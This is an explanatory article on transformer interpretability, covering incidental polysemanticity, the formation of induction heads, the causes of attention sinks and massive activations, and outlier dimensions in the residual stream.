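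Features are often spread across many neurons. Researchers often look for them with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break down a model's internal values into simpler parts. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features in the same language model. If a feature appears in one analysis and not in another, the reason may therefore be a difference between the autoencoders.

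### Neurons with two roles by chance

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. A common explanation is that when a network has more features to represent than neurons, some features may have to share a neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that because a network has a limited number of neurons, it must trade off how well it represents different features. On this account, a neuron responds to both French and chemical formulas because sharing lets the network represent more features.

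But two features can also end up on one neuron by chance, which is called incidental polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and others on how this happens even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can put the same neuron in the best position to learn several features. Noise, or a penalty that favours few active neurons, can then preserve the arrangement. Lecomte and others established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

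Two features could easily share a neuron by chance, even when there are far more neurons than features. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and 100 features, and each feature goes to a neuron at random. At least 900 neurons will have no feature, yet on average about five pairs of features will share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, the average falls to about half a pair.

Real features may not be distributed so randomly, but the calculation suggests a test. If lack of room is the only cause, features should stop sharing neurons once each can have its own. If chance contributes, some sharing should remain in larger networks and gradually become rarer. Researchers can't tell these causes apart just by looking at which features a neuron responds to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that researchers who claim a network represents more features than it has neurons must show that they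 can recover that many features from its internal values.

Changing a network's starting values provides another kind of evidence. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied small networks that had to pick out individual features from mixed inputs. Some started with a negative bias, a constant added to each neuron's input that keeps the neuron inactive unless the rest of the input is strong enough. In these networks, a large share of neurons came to respond to just one feature, even when there were fewer neurons than features. This did not happen without the negative bias, and adding it did not raise the loss. Ordinary starting values therefore led more neurons in these small networks to respond to several features than the task required.

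A shortage of neurons still mattered. Networks whose neurons each responded to one feature did better when neurons outnumbered features, but worse when neurons were scarce. In a network with too few neurons, a shared neuron may therefore be a useful compromise. In a network with neurons to spare, each of the neuron's two responses may have lowered the loss, but their sharing a neuron may be only a by-product. In that case, no hidden connection between French and chemical formulas explains why one neuron responds to both.

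## What is known about why induction heads form?

Of all the components in language models, induction heads probably have the best-studied origin. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. It does this for almost any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. (L10H7 and similar heads do the opposite and make the repeated continuation less likely.)

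### How two heads continue a pattern

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Byron" and later comes to "Ada" again. The circuit predicts "Byron" in three steps:

1. At "Byron", a previous-token head attends to the token just before it and adds to the residual stream the information that this token was "Ada".
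2. At the second "Ada", the induction head, which is in a later layer, looks for a position whose stream holds the information "preceded by Ada". It finds "Byron".
3. The induction head copies "Byron" into the prediction, which raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because a head attends by comparing a query, calculated from the current position, with a key, calculated from each position it can attend to. In the first layer, the key at "Byron" contains nothing about the word before it, so no head there can find "the token that followed Ada". A head in an earlier layer must first add that information to the "Byron" position.

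To find induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much a head attends to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. Because the sequence is random, the model can't rely on familiar phrases.

Gradient descent follows only immediate improvements in the loss, so it is hard to see how either head in this circuit could start to form. The previous-token head supplies information that seems useless until an induction head reads it, and the induction head cannot find a match until that information is there.

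### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the input to predict later text better. Their measure was the difference in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

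Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve also had a small bump there, the only one during training. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The predictions that changed were the ones we would expect. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" where it first appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

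This timing is only correlational evidence. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with the window, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition. But most of the models saw the same text in the same order, and something else that developed at the same time could have caused both the heads and the improvement.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

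new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at "Byron" can now include information about "Ada" without the help of another head, so one layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

This is stronger evidence than the timing, because the researchers changed one thing and the outcome changed too. It also suggests that the need for two heads to work together is part of what normally delays in-context learning. It doesn't explain how the two heads come to work together in an ordinary transformer.

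### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this obstacle with a method they call clamping. They set chosen activations (the network's internal values) to constants or calculated values throughout training, and let everything else learn as usual. For example, researchers can give a network perfect previous-token attention from the first step and see how the rest of the circuit forms.

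The networks were transformers with two layers of attention and no neurons. Each input showed two handwritten characters with a label after each, then one of the two characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. The researchers chose the labels at random for every input, so the network had to read them from the context instead of memorising them.

At first, the network learned only to split its probability between the two labels it had seen, which gave an accuracy of about 50%. After a long plateau, the loss fell abruptly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

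Singh and colleagues explain the abruptness with a simple model, which becomes simpler still with single numbers in place of the lists they used. Suppose the output depends on the product of three quantities a, b and c, the correct product is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

and the other two follow the same pattern. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because the product of the other two is 0.01. The total product takes about 8 units of time to climb from 0.001 to 0.1, then only 2 more to reach 0.9. Someone watching the loss would see a plateau followed by a sudden fall, although no single quantity ever jumps.

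If b and c are clamped at 1 instead, a initially grows about 90 times as fast, and the product reaches 0.9 after about 2.2 units of time, without a plateau. Researchers can therefore look for the interacting parts of a real circuit by clamping some of them and checking whether the plateau remains.

| Supplied from the start | Left to form | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
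| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Everything the previous-token head does | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth |

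Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the sudden change: the previous-token head, the matching of the current token to the stored information, and the copying of the result to the output. Earlier researchers mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

Separating the parts also helped to explain delays in learning. When the researchers increased the number of different characters, the whole circuit formed later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn while copying had not. When they increased the number of labels, copying became much slower to learn, but matching did not.

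Barez and colleagues instead attribute the sharp change in these experiments to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues also saw a sudden change in networks with only one working head in the second layer.

Clamping shows that each part forms easily once the parts it works with are in place. This doesn't fully explain how induction heads form in normal training, where none of the parts is in place at the start.

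### How the first part can start to grow

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, solved this problem for a very simple transformer. It receives a list of N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and should output that item's label. The network has two attention layers and a final linear layer, and all its weights start at zero.

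Muşat and colleagues prove that the symmetry of this task confines training to 19 independent quantities, however large the network is. Only three of them become large, and together they form the induction circuit. When the researchers let only these three change, the circuit formed slightly faster, so the other 16 were not needed for it to start forming.

They then prove that, under a few further assumptions, the three always develop in the same order:

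1. *Copying.* An attention head with zero weights attends equally to everything, so its output is the average of all the items and labels. The correct label is part of that average, which makes passing a little of it to the output better than giving no answer.
2. *Matching.* The untrained first layer also averages what came before. The fifth item makes up a tenth of the average at its own label, a twelfth at the next label and nothing at earlier ones. This is a weak clue to which label belongs to the item, but it is enough for the second layer to start matching.
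3. *Attention to the previous token.* With copying and matching in place, any sharpening of the first layer's attention immediately improves the answer, so this part now develops quickly.

The circuit can start growing because untrained attention already does each job, though badly. The benefit of the first step is tiny. The best use of the plain average reduces the squared error by about 4% with 10 pairs and about 0.5% with 100. For long lists, the time until copying develops is proportional to N, and the time until the whole circuit has formed is proportional to N².

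Here the network learns to copy first, although copying is the last step in the finished circuit. Someone who worked out the mechanism from the finished network might easily have guessed the reverse order. Singh and colleagues' network may have gone through a similar first stage, since during its plateau it gave equal probability to the two labels in the context.

The proof requires idealised conditions, including zero starting weights, gradient flow and a correct answer that always belongs to the last pair in the list. Language models start from random weights, have many more layers and learn thousands of other things at the same time, so their heads may develop in a different order. But the proof shows that gradient descent can gradually build a circuit from parts that look useless on their own, without relying on chance.

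### Tracing heads to training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the text that strengthens induction heads in actual language models. They started from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. The usual version estimates the effect on the loss for some test example. Theirs estimates the effect on one component:

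influence of sample z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on sample z. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves, and f is a score for how well the component does its job, such as continuing repeated sequences. All derivatives are with respect to the component's own weights, with the rest of the network held fixed. The term −H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how those weights would shift if the sample counted more in training. Multiplying that shift by ∇f estimates the resulting change in the score.

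In a made-up example, a component has a single weight, the slope of the sample's loss is −0.2, the curvature is 0.5 and the slope of the score is 3. The influence is 0.2 × 3/0.5 = 1.2, so giving the sample a small extra weight ε raises the score by about 1.2ε. For a component with 100,000 weights, the curvature would be a table of 10 billion second derivatives, so the researchers used an approximation that takes much less computation.

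The formula leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens a previous-token head also helps the induction head that depends on it, but this does not count towards the induction head's score. Chen, Luo and Pan accept this limitation because including every indirect effect would make it hard to tell which head a sample had affected.

An influence score is an estimate, so the researchers tested the scores by retraining the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They focused on the period when induction heads form. They kept the original settings, seed and data order, but either removed or repeated the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the samples. Removing them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The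 method also worked for previous-token heads.

Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive. They included LaTeX (a typesetting language for technical documents), XML (a data format with recurring tags), computer code, database records and repeated strings of meaningless characters. This makes sense, since an induction head can predict such text well after seeing only a little of it.

To check that the repetitive structure itself mattered, Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 of these samples and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16%, depending on model size. Patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than patterns taken from the larger model did.

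In these models, the most influential samples affected how quickly induction heads formed, but whether they formed depended on the wider data, which also contains plenty of repetition. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential samples. The heads also kept strengthening when the researchers blocked 95% of these samples from affecting the weights for a short period. The samples were spread evenly through training, with no sudden increase just before the heads appeared.

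### How much repetition the heads need

Removing a tenth of the samples cannot show what would happen if text were much less repetitive. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this more directly by controlling how often pairs of tokens recurred. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, and varied two properties:

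- *Frequency* is how often a token A appears again after an earlier A B.
- *Reliability* is how often B then follows again.

Induction heads did not form below certain combinations of frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not at a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%, even though 3% of all tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. In the second case, a head that copied the token that followed the earlier occurrence would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

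Together with the retraining of the Pythia models, this suggests that repetition is one of the reasons induction heads form, but that ordinary text has so much of it that removing the most repetitive tenth only slows their formation. In another experiment, on natural text, Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages with repeated pairs. This made the heads weaker and slower to develop, but didn't significantly change when they began to form, except at the lowest share, where they failed to form.

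Repetition did not always produce induction heads. In some of the artificial texts, each token was independent of the one before it except for the added repetitions. Even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, where an induction head would presumably have been very useful, models trained on these texts did not develop induction heads by the usual attention measure, though other measures found some similar behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that if the current token normally carries no information about the next one, a model may not learn to use earlier tokens in this way.

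This cannot be a general requirement, because induction heads formed in the tasks of Singh and Muşat and their colleagues, where the labels were random. But it suggests that a circuit may not form if nothing leads training towards it, even if the complete circuit would lower the loss.

When the heads begin to form depends on other factors. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training steps before this point was approximately

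574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 steps but 410 million tokens. A larger batch therefore brings the heads sooner in steps and later in tokens. The formula matched models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters closely, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

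In this formula, induction heads form sooner when sequences are longer, whereas in the theory of Muşat and colleagues, longer lists delay them. Both results can be right, because a longer list only makes the correct label harder to find, while a longer stretch of natural text also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step.

The formula predicts when induction heads form but doesn't explain why. Biderman and colleagues point out more generally that someone can fit a curve to past training runs without understanding what caused the results of those runs.

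### What happens to the heads later

In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, the first layer's heads contributed directly to the output early in training, perhaps through fixed associations between particular tokens. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although the second layer still depended on information from some of these heads. The researchers tested the whole layer at once, so their result does not show whether individual heads changed roles.

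Most of the induction heads in the same network also became dispensable. Several of the eight heads in the second layer continued patterns. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any one of the others made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one working head in that layer, which reached the same accuracy but more slowly. The extra heads seem to have sped up training, though the finished network hardly depends on them. As with self-repair in Pythia, this redundancy arose without dropout.

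A 2023 study led by Singh found that in-context learning can fade if training continues for long enough. Singh and colleagues chose their later task partly because of this finding. They suggest that in-context learning may fade when a network has several competing ways to solve a task. If each character always had the same label, for instance, a network could at first read the label from the context and later memorise it in its weights. Their own task rules out memorisation, so it cannot show why in-context learning fades, and they leave the question open.

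In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning stayed at about the same level after the sudden change, but they note that its mechanism could have changed over the rest of training. Their evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning is therefore stronger for the time when the heads form than for the finished model.

### Which of the four questions have answers

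In small attention-only transformers, ablating induction heads removes almost all in-context learning, so their role in it is fairly clear. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence for large models as weaker and mainly correlational. Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model also did more than copy. One attended to the matching word in another language during translation, and another recognised lines that followed the same template.

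Chen, Luo and Pan found that their interventions changed in-context learning along with the induction heads. This supports a connection between the two, but repetitive text might have improved in-context learning through other components, and the researchers accept that hidden causes remain possible. Aoyama and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that a different set of heads is responsible for learning new tasks from a few examples. The role of induction heads in large models is therefore still disputed.

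The heads formed largely because they reduced the network's errors on repeated sequences. The changes in individual predictions, the influential samples and the experiments with artificial text all support this. But the cause may have been different at the beginning. In the theory of Muşat and colleagues, copying starts to grow before the network can match anything, because an average of the context is better than no answer.

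Researchers have made the most progress on identifying which factors affect the formation of induction heads, because they have varied so many of them. Which factors matter depends on which cases are compared.

| Comparison | Factors that made the difference |
|---|---|
| Induction heads or none | Two attention layers or smeared keys, and enough reliable repetition |
| Formation after few or many steps | Batch size and sequence length |
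| Fast or slow growth | The amount of highly repetitive text |
| Slow matching or slow copying, in the labelling task | The number of characters or the number of labels |

The least understood of the four questions is why one head becomes an induction head and its neighbour does not. The difference does not seem to come from the data, since Chen, Luo and Pan found that much the same samples strengthen different induction heads in a model. The starting weights probably matter, because interchangeable heads that training treats alike can only end up different if they start with different weights.

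Singh and colleagues found some evidence for this by training the same network from the same starting weights eight times, each time with a different head working alone in the second layer. Head 3 learned fastest, and it was also the first to form and the strongest when all eight trained together. They suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss. But Head 1, which came second in the full network, was the third slowest on its own, so the heads must also affect one another. Even in this small network, a head's speed on its own predicted only which head would come first, whereas in modular addition a neuron's own starting weights were enough to predict its role.

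## How are rival reasons for the same role told apart?

In many language models, most attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. Full stops and line breaks can also be sinks, as can patches of plain background in models that process images.

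Heads attend to sink tokens even though these tokens carry little information. Researchers have proposed several explanations and, as with negative heads, more than one is consistent with a finished model. But for sinks, researchers have also trained many new models, changing or removing one suspected cause in each.

### How a head can do nothing

An attention head gives a score to every token it can attend to, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

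weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the score of token i. The head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, each of which holds what the head would copy from that token. The weights always add up to 1, so the head has no direct way to attend to nothing.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens and none of them is relevant. If they all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Now suppose the first token always scores 5 and has a value vector close to zero. It gets 94% of the weight, because exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1 for each of the other nine tokens. The head then outputs almost nothing. If one of the other tokens becomes relevant and scores 8, it gets 95% of the weight and the first token's share falls to 5%.

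Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a gate:

output = (1 − weight of the sink) × (output the head would have if it ignored the sink)

In the example, the first factor is 0.06 when nothing is relevant and 0.95 when something is. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several models with sinks. Setting it to exactly zero barely changed performance.

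*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads from earlier research that work this way. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

### Four possible reasons

This mechanism leaves several possible answers to the why-question:

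- *The weights must add up to one.* A head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a near-zero value vector is a safe place.
- *Sinks limit mixing.* Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and too much blending could make the tokens hard to tell apart. Federico Barbero and co-authors argued in 2025 that sinks keep this under control.
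- *Training favours them.* The optimiser and architecture might steer training towards models with sinks, even if models without them would do equally well. Tianyu Guo and co-authors studied in 2024 how sinks develop during training.
- *The task requires them.* There may be tasks that a softmax model cannot do without a sink.

Some of these reasons are compatible. The danger of too much mixing would explain why doing nothing is useful for a head, and the sum-to-one constraint would explain why doing nothing takes the form of a sink. The last two conflict more directly. If a task requires a sink, the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions cannot explain why a model that succeeds at the task has a sink.

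### A proof that some models must have a sink

Ran-Milo proved that such tasks exist. In his example, each input begins with a start token that has no content. One later token is a trigger, the rest are ordinary, and all of these later tokens contain random numbers. The model must output the average of the trigger and the ordinary tokens before it when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

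For a model with one layer of softmax attention, the proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model does the task almost perfectly but, at some ordinary position, gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token.
2. The output there must be almost zero, so the model must turn that token's content into a value vector close to zero.
3. Because the content is random, the model must do the same to a whole range of tokens, including some that differ clearly from one another.
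4. If we put two of these tokens before the same trigger, the correct averages are clearly different. But the model has erased the difference between the tokens, so it cannot give the correct answer for both.

The start token avoids this problem because the model never needs to copy anything from it, so its value vector can be zero without hurting the model's performance.

The exact theorem is that for any small ε and δ, there is an error η such that a model whose largest error is at most η gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every ordinary position, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For models with more layers, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer and at one ordinary position. This matches what he found when he trained a model with four layers of four heads, where some heads had strong sinks but one in the last layer hardly attended to the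 start token.

He also proved that ReLU attention can do the task perfectly without attending to the start token. ReLU attention turns negative scores into zeros and does not require the weights to sum to one, so a head can output zero by giving every token zero weight. The ReLU models he trained developed no sinks.

A necessity proof supports an unusually strong claim about why a component exists. No optimiser, seed or set of starting weights could have produced a softmax model that does this task well without a sink. But like the margin argument for waves in modular addition, the proof is only about the final model. It doesn't show which weight change starts a sink, which head develops one first, or whether training will find a good solution at all.

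To apply the proof to a language model, we would also have to know that some of its heads have a task of this kind. The apostrophe head suggests that some do. But the theorem covers only models with very small errors, and a head in a language model may perform well enough while adding a little noise to the stream.

Ran-Milo concludes that the fundamental driver of sinks is softmax normalisation, not the task or the optimisation. This is right if we compare softmax with ReLU attention on his task. But if we keep softmax and vary the task, the task can determine whether a sink forms, since the proof gives no reason to expect one in a head that never has to output zero.

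### Removing the sum-to-one constraint

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced softmax in language models with a function whose weights need not add up to one:

weight of token i = max(exp(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |exp(xⱼ) − 1|

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the sum in the denominator. With scores of 2, −1 and −1, for example, the weights are 0.83, 0 and 0. If all the scores are negative, all the weights are zero and the head outputs nothing.

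Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In models with 340 million parameters, 63% of heads had a sink with softmax and none had one with softpick. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the shares were 15% and zero. The softpick models still had heads that did nothing on some texts, but on those texts the heads gave every token a weight of zero.

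This is good evidence that the constraint matters, but softpick differs from softmax in two ways. It lets a head ignore individual tokens completely, and it lets the weights add up to less than one. Zuhri and colleagues also compared several other functions in short training runs of 10,000 steps, which helps separate the effects of these two differences.

| Attention function | Must the weights add up to one? | Heads with a sink |
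|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 35% |
| Softmax that gives negative scores zero weight | Yes | 26% |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | No | 16% |
| Softmax with a learned amount added to the denominator | No | 9% |
| Softmax followed by a gate | Yes | 2% |
| Softpick | No | 0% |

In the second row, letting the model ignore individual tokens removes few of the sinks. Relaxing the constraint that its weights add up to one has a larger effect, but the third and fourth rows show that a model can develop sinks without that constraint. The fifth row is the most surprising, because the sinks almost disappear even though the constraint is still there.

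### Giving each head a switch

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, studied this kind of gate in larger models. The gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the residual stream at the current token. On average, the first token received 46.7% of all attention in models without the gate and 4.8% in models with it.

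A head with a gate can switch itself off directly, so it doesn't need an attention sink even though its attention weights still add up to one. The sum-to-one constraint therefore leads to sinks mainly when a head has no better way to output nothing.

The gated models also predicted text better and trained more stably. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to the nonlinear step that a gate adds. That step, or the extra weights, could also explain why the sinks disappeared.

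In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing different gates. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. In the standard model, 46% of heads had a sink. The share was 41% when each head had a gate with one learned setting for all texts, and also when the gate depended only on the position in the text. It was 31% when the gate depended only on which token the head was reading, and 6% when the gate could respond to the current contents of the residual stream.

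Adding a gate therefore has little effect unless the gate can respond to the context and each head has its own. When all the heads shared a single gate that responded to the context, 31% of them still had sinks. This supports the theory that sinks form because heads need to switch off independently of one another.

The same experiments give some evidence that optimisation matters too. The share of heads with sinks ranged from 19% at the lowest learning rate to 52% at a rate eight times as high. Better-trained models generally had more sinks, so this may only reflect how well each model had learned. But when Sun and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling as far as usual during training, the share rose to 57% even though the model predicted text worse. Optimisation settings can thus produce more sinks without improving the model, but they do not seem to be enough to cause sinks on their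 own, because models with a suitable gate hardly develop any.

### Why softpick does worse in larger models

Softpick matched softmax at 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion its training loss was 0.12 higher and it did worse on every benchmark. The gated models have hardly any sinks and do better than ordinary ones, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that larger models need sinks.

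Zuhri and colleagues suggested two other explanations. One is that many tokens in a long text have negative scores, and all of them increase the denominator, which shrinks the weights of the relevant tokens. The other is that heads can become stuck at zero. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger softpick model were almost always inactive, compared with 9% in the smaller one.

In *Underscoring the Problem*, Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) split the denominator into D⁺, the sum over tokens with positive scores, and D⁻, the sum over tokens with negative scores. The denominator affects training in both the forward pass, when the network calculates its output, and the backward pass, when the computer calculates the gradient. Sood and colleagues used a technique that lets the two passes use different denominators.

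| Forward pass | Backward pass | Result from random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| D⁺ + D⁻ | D⁺ + D⁻ (softpick) | Trains stably |
| D⁺ + D⁻ | D⁺ | Trains stably |
| D⁺ | D⁺ + D⁻ | Loss stays at the level of random guessing |

The last version fails from the beginning. In every layer of the untrained network, some positions had only negative scores, so D⁺ was zero and the head received no gradient. Where D⁺ was close to zero, dividing by it produced gradients more than a trillion times too large. D⁻ prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

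The second version differs from softpick only in its gradient, but that difference may affect what the model learns. At 230 million parameters, the model using the second version had 23 inactive heads, compared with 29 for softpick. It always found a number hidden in a text of about 1,000 tokens, while the softpick model never did. At 130 million parameters, the softpick model found the number 99.8% of the time. Sood and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so these differences could be due to chance.

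These results concern why softpick trains badly, not why softmax models develop sinks. They matter for the second question because they weaken the argument that softpick does worse for lack of sinks, since its denominator can harm training in other ways. Sood and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effects of the forward and backward passes, because every version that failed combined a small forward denominator with a backward pass that included D⁻.

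### Sinks without massive activations

In most language models, a sink token also has a few enormous values in its residual stream, called massive activations, which are often thousands of times as large as usual. Sinks and massive activations nearly always occur together, so a natural guess is that one exists to support the other.

Sun and colleagues worked out how they are connected in Llama 2 7B:

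1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in much the same way in every text. This turns its representation towards a particular direction.
2. An early block of neurons strongly amplifies anything that points in this direction, and adds huge values to a few dimensions of the stream.
3. Before the next attention layer reads the stream, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length. The huge values make every other value tiny by comparison, so all sink tokens now look almost identical.
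4. Heads can easily learn to give this one fixed pattern a high score.

Near the end of the network, another block adds equally large values with the opposite sign, which removes the massive activations.

Someone who had only this detailed explanation of how the model makes its sinks might conclude that sinks require massive activations, and that massive activations form because of SwiGLU, the neuron design that amplifies them in Llama. Sun and colleagues tested both ideas by training new models.

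| Change to the standard 7-billion-parameter model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 3,818 |
| Simple linear layers instead of SwiGLU neurons | 59% | 688 |
| More attention layers instead of neurons | 74% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 45% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42% | 92 |
| A function that squashes each value separately, instead of normalisation | 61% | 153 |
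| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13% | 38,470 |

Large activations and attention sinks both occurred without SwiGLU neurons, so SwiGLU isn't the reason that either exists. Without these neurons, the large activations were smaller and built up gradually over several layers instead of appearing in one step, and sinks were more common.

The other changes separate sinks from massive activations. Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, while changing where the loss counted removed most of the sinks and made the massive activations ten times as large. None of these four changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because the standard design normalises each block's input but not its output. Large values can therefore accumulate in the stream, and training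 uses them to form sinks, though sinks can form in other ways when large values are unavailable.

The last row is a problem for a simple version of the sum-to-one theory. When the loss counted only positions 2,048 to 4,096, just 1% of heads had a sink, even though the model still used ordinary softmax. Sun and colleagues believe that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, and that models develop them because ordinary training includes many predictions from short contexts.

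Another possible explanation is that a head doesn't need a sink to do nothing if it has enough tokens to attend to. If value vectors were equally long and pointed in random directions, the average of ten would be about 32% as long as one of them, but the average of a thousand would be only about 3% as long. Late in a text, a head could then spread its attention evenly and add very little to the stream. This would not contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, because such a head would still make small errors. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

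The result doesn't obviously fit the mixing theory either. A model has more tokens to mix late in a text, so we might expect sinks to be more useful there. In models that trained on all positions, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with sinks only from 42% to 46%. But the experiments measured sinks, not mixing, and mixing may depend more on the number of layers than on the length of the text. Of the four reasons, the mixing theory has the least direct support from these experiments.

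### Outlier dimensions and Adam

Another question about massive activations, unrelated to attention, is why the huge values appear in particular dimensions of the residual stream.

Tim Dettmers found that some dimensions of the stream in large transformers hold values up to 20 times as large as any others. In theory, no dimension should be special. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through a table of weights, so if we rotated the stream and adjusted the tables to match, the model would compute the same function with different numbers in each dimension. We would therefore expect a feature to point in an arbitrary direction and be spread over all the dimensions.

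Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause at the AI company Anthropic. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, they found between 20 and 60 of these outlier dimensions in a typical layer. To measure how uneven the dimensions were, they used kurtosis. For values that average zero, this is

kurtosis = (average of the fourth powers) / (average of the squares)²

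Values from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. If one of a vector's 1,280 values is 20 and the rest are 1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, the kurtosis is about 73. If we rotate the vector randomly, the large value spreads over all the dimensions and the kurtosis falls to about 3. A kurtosis far above 3 is therefore a sign that something favours particular dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues tested several suspects:

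- *LayerNorm.* The usual version of this normalisation subtracts the average and scales each dimension separately, so it does treat the dimensions as special. The researchers trained a model with a version that does neither. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.
- *Rounding errors.* Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small values in separate dimensions. The researchers rotated the finished model, which would have spoiled any such arrangement, and its loss hardly changed.
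- *Rounding errors during training.* They trained a model that rotated the stream whenever a layer wrote to it and reversed the rotation whenever a layer read from it. The model learned just as well. The outliers disappeared from the stream itself, but were still there in the unrotated values that the layers worked with.

In another model, where each layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared everywhere. This suggests that the outliers form when many layers share the same dimensions.

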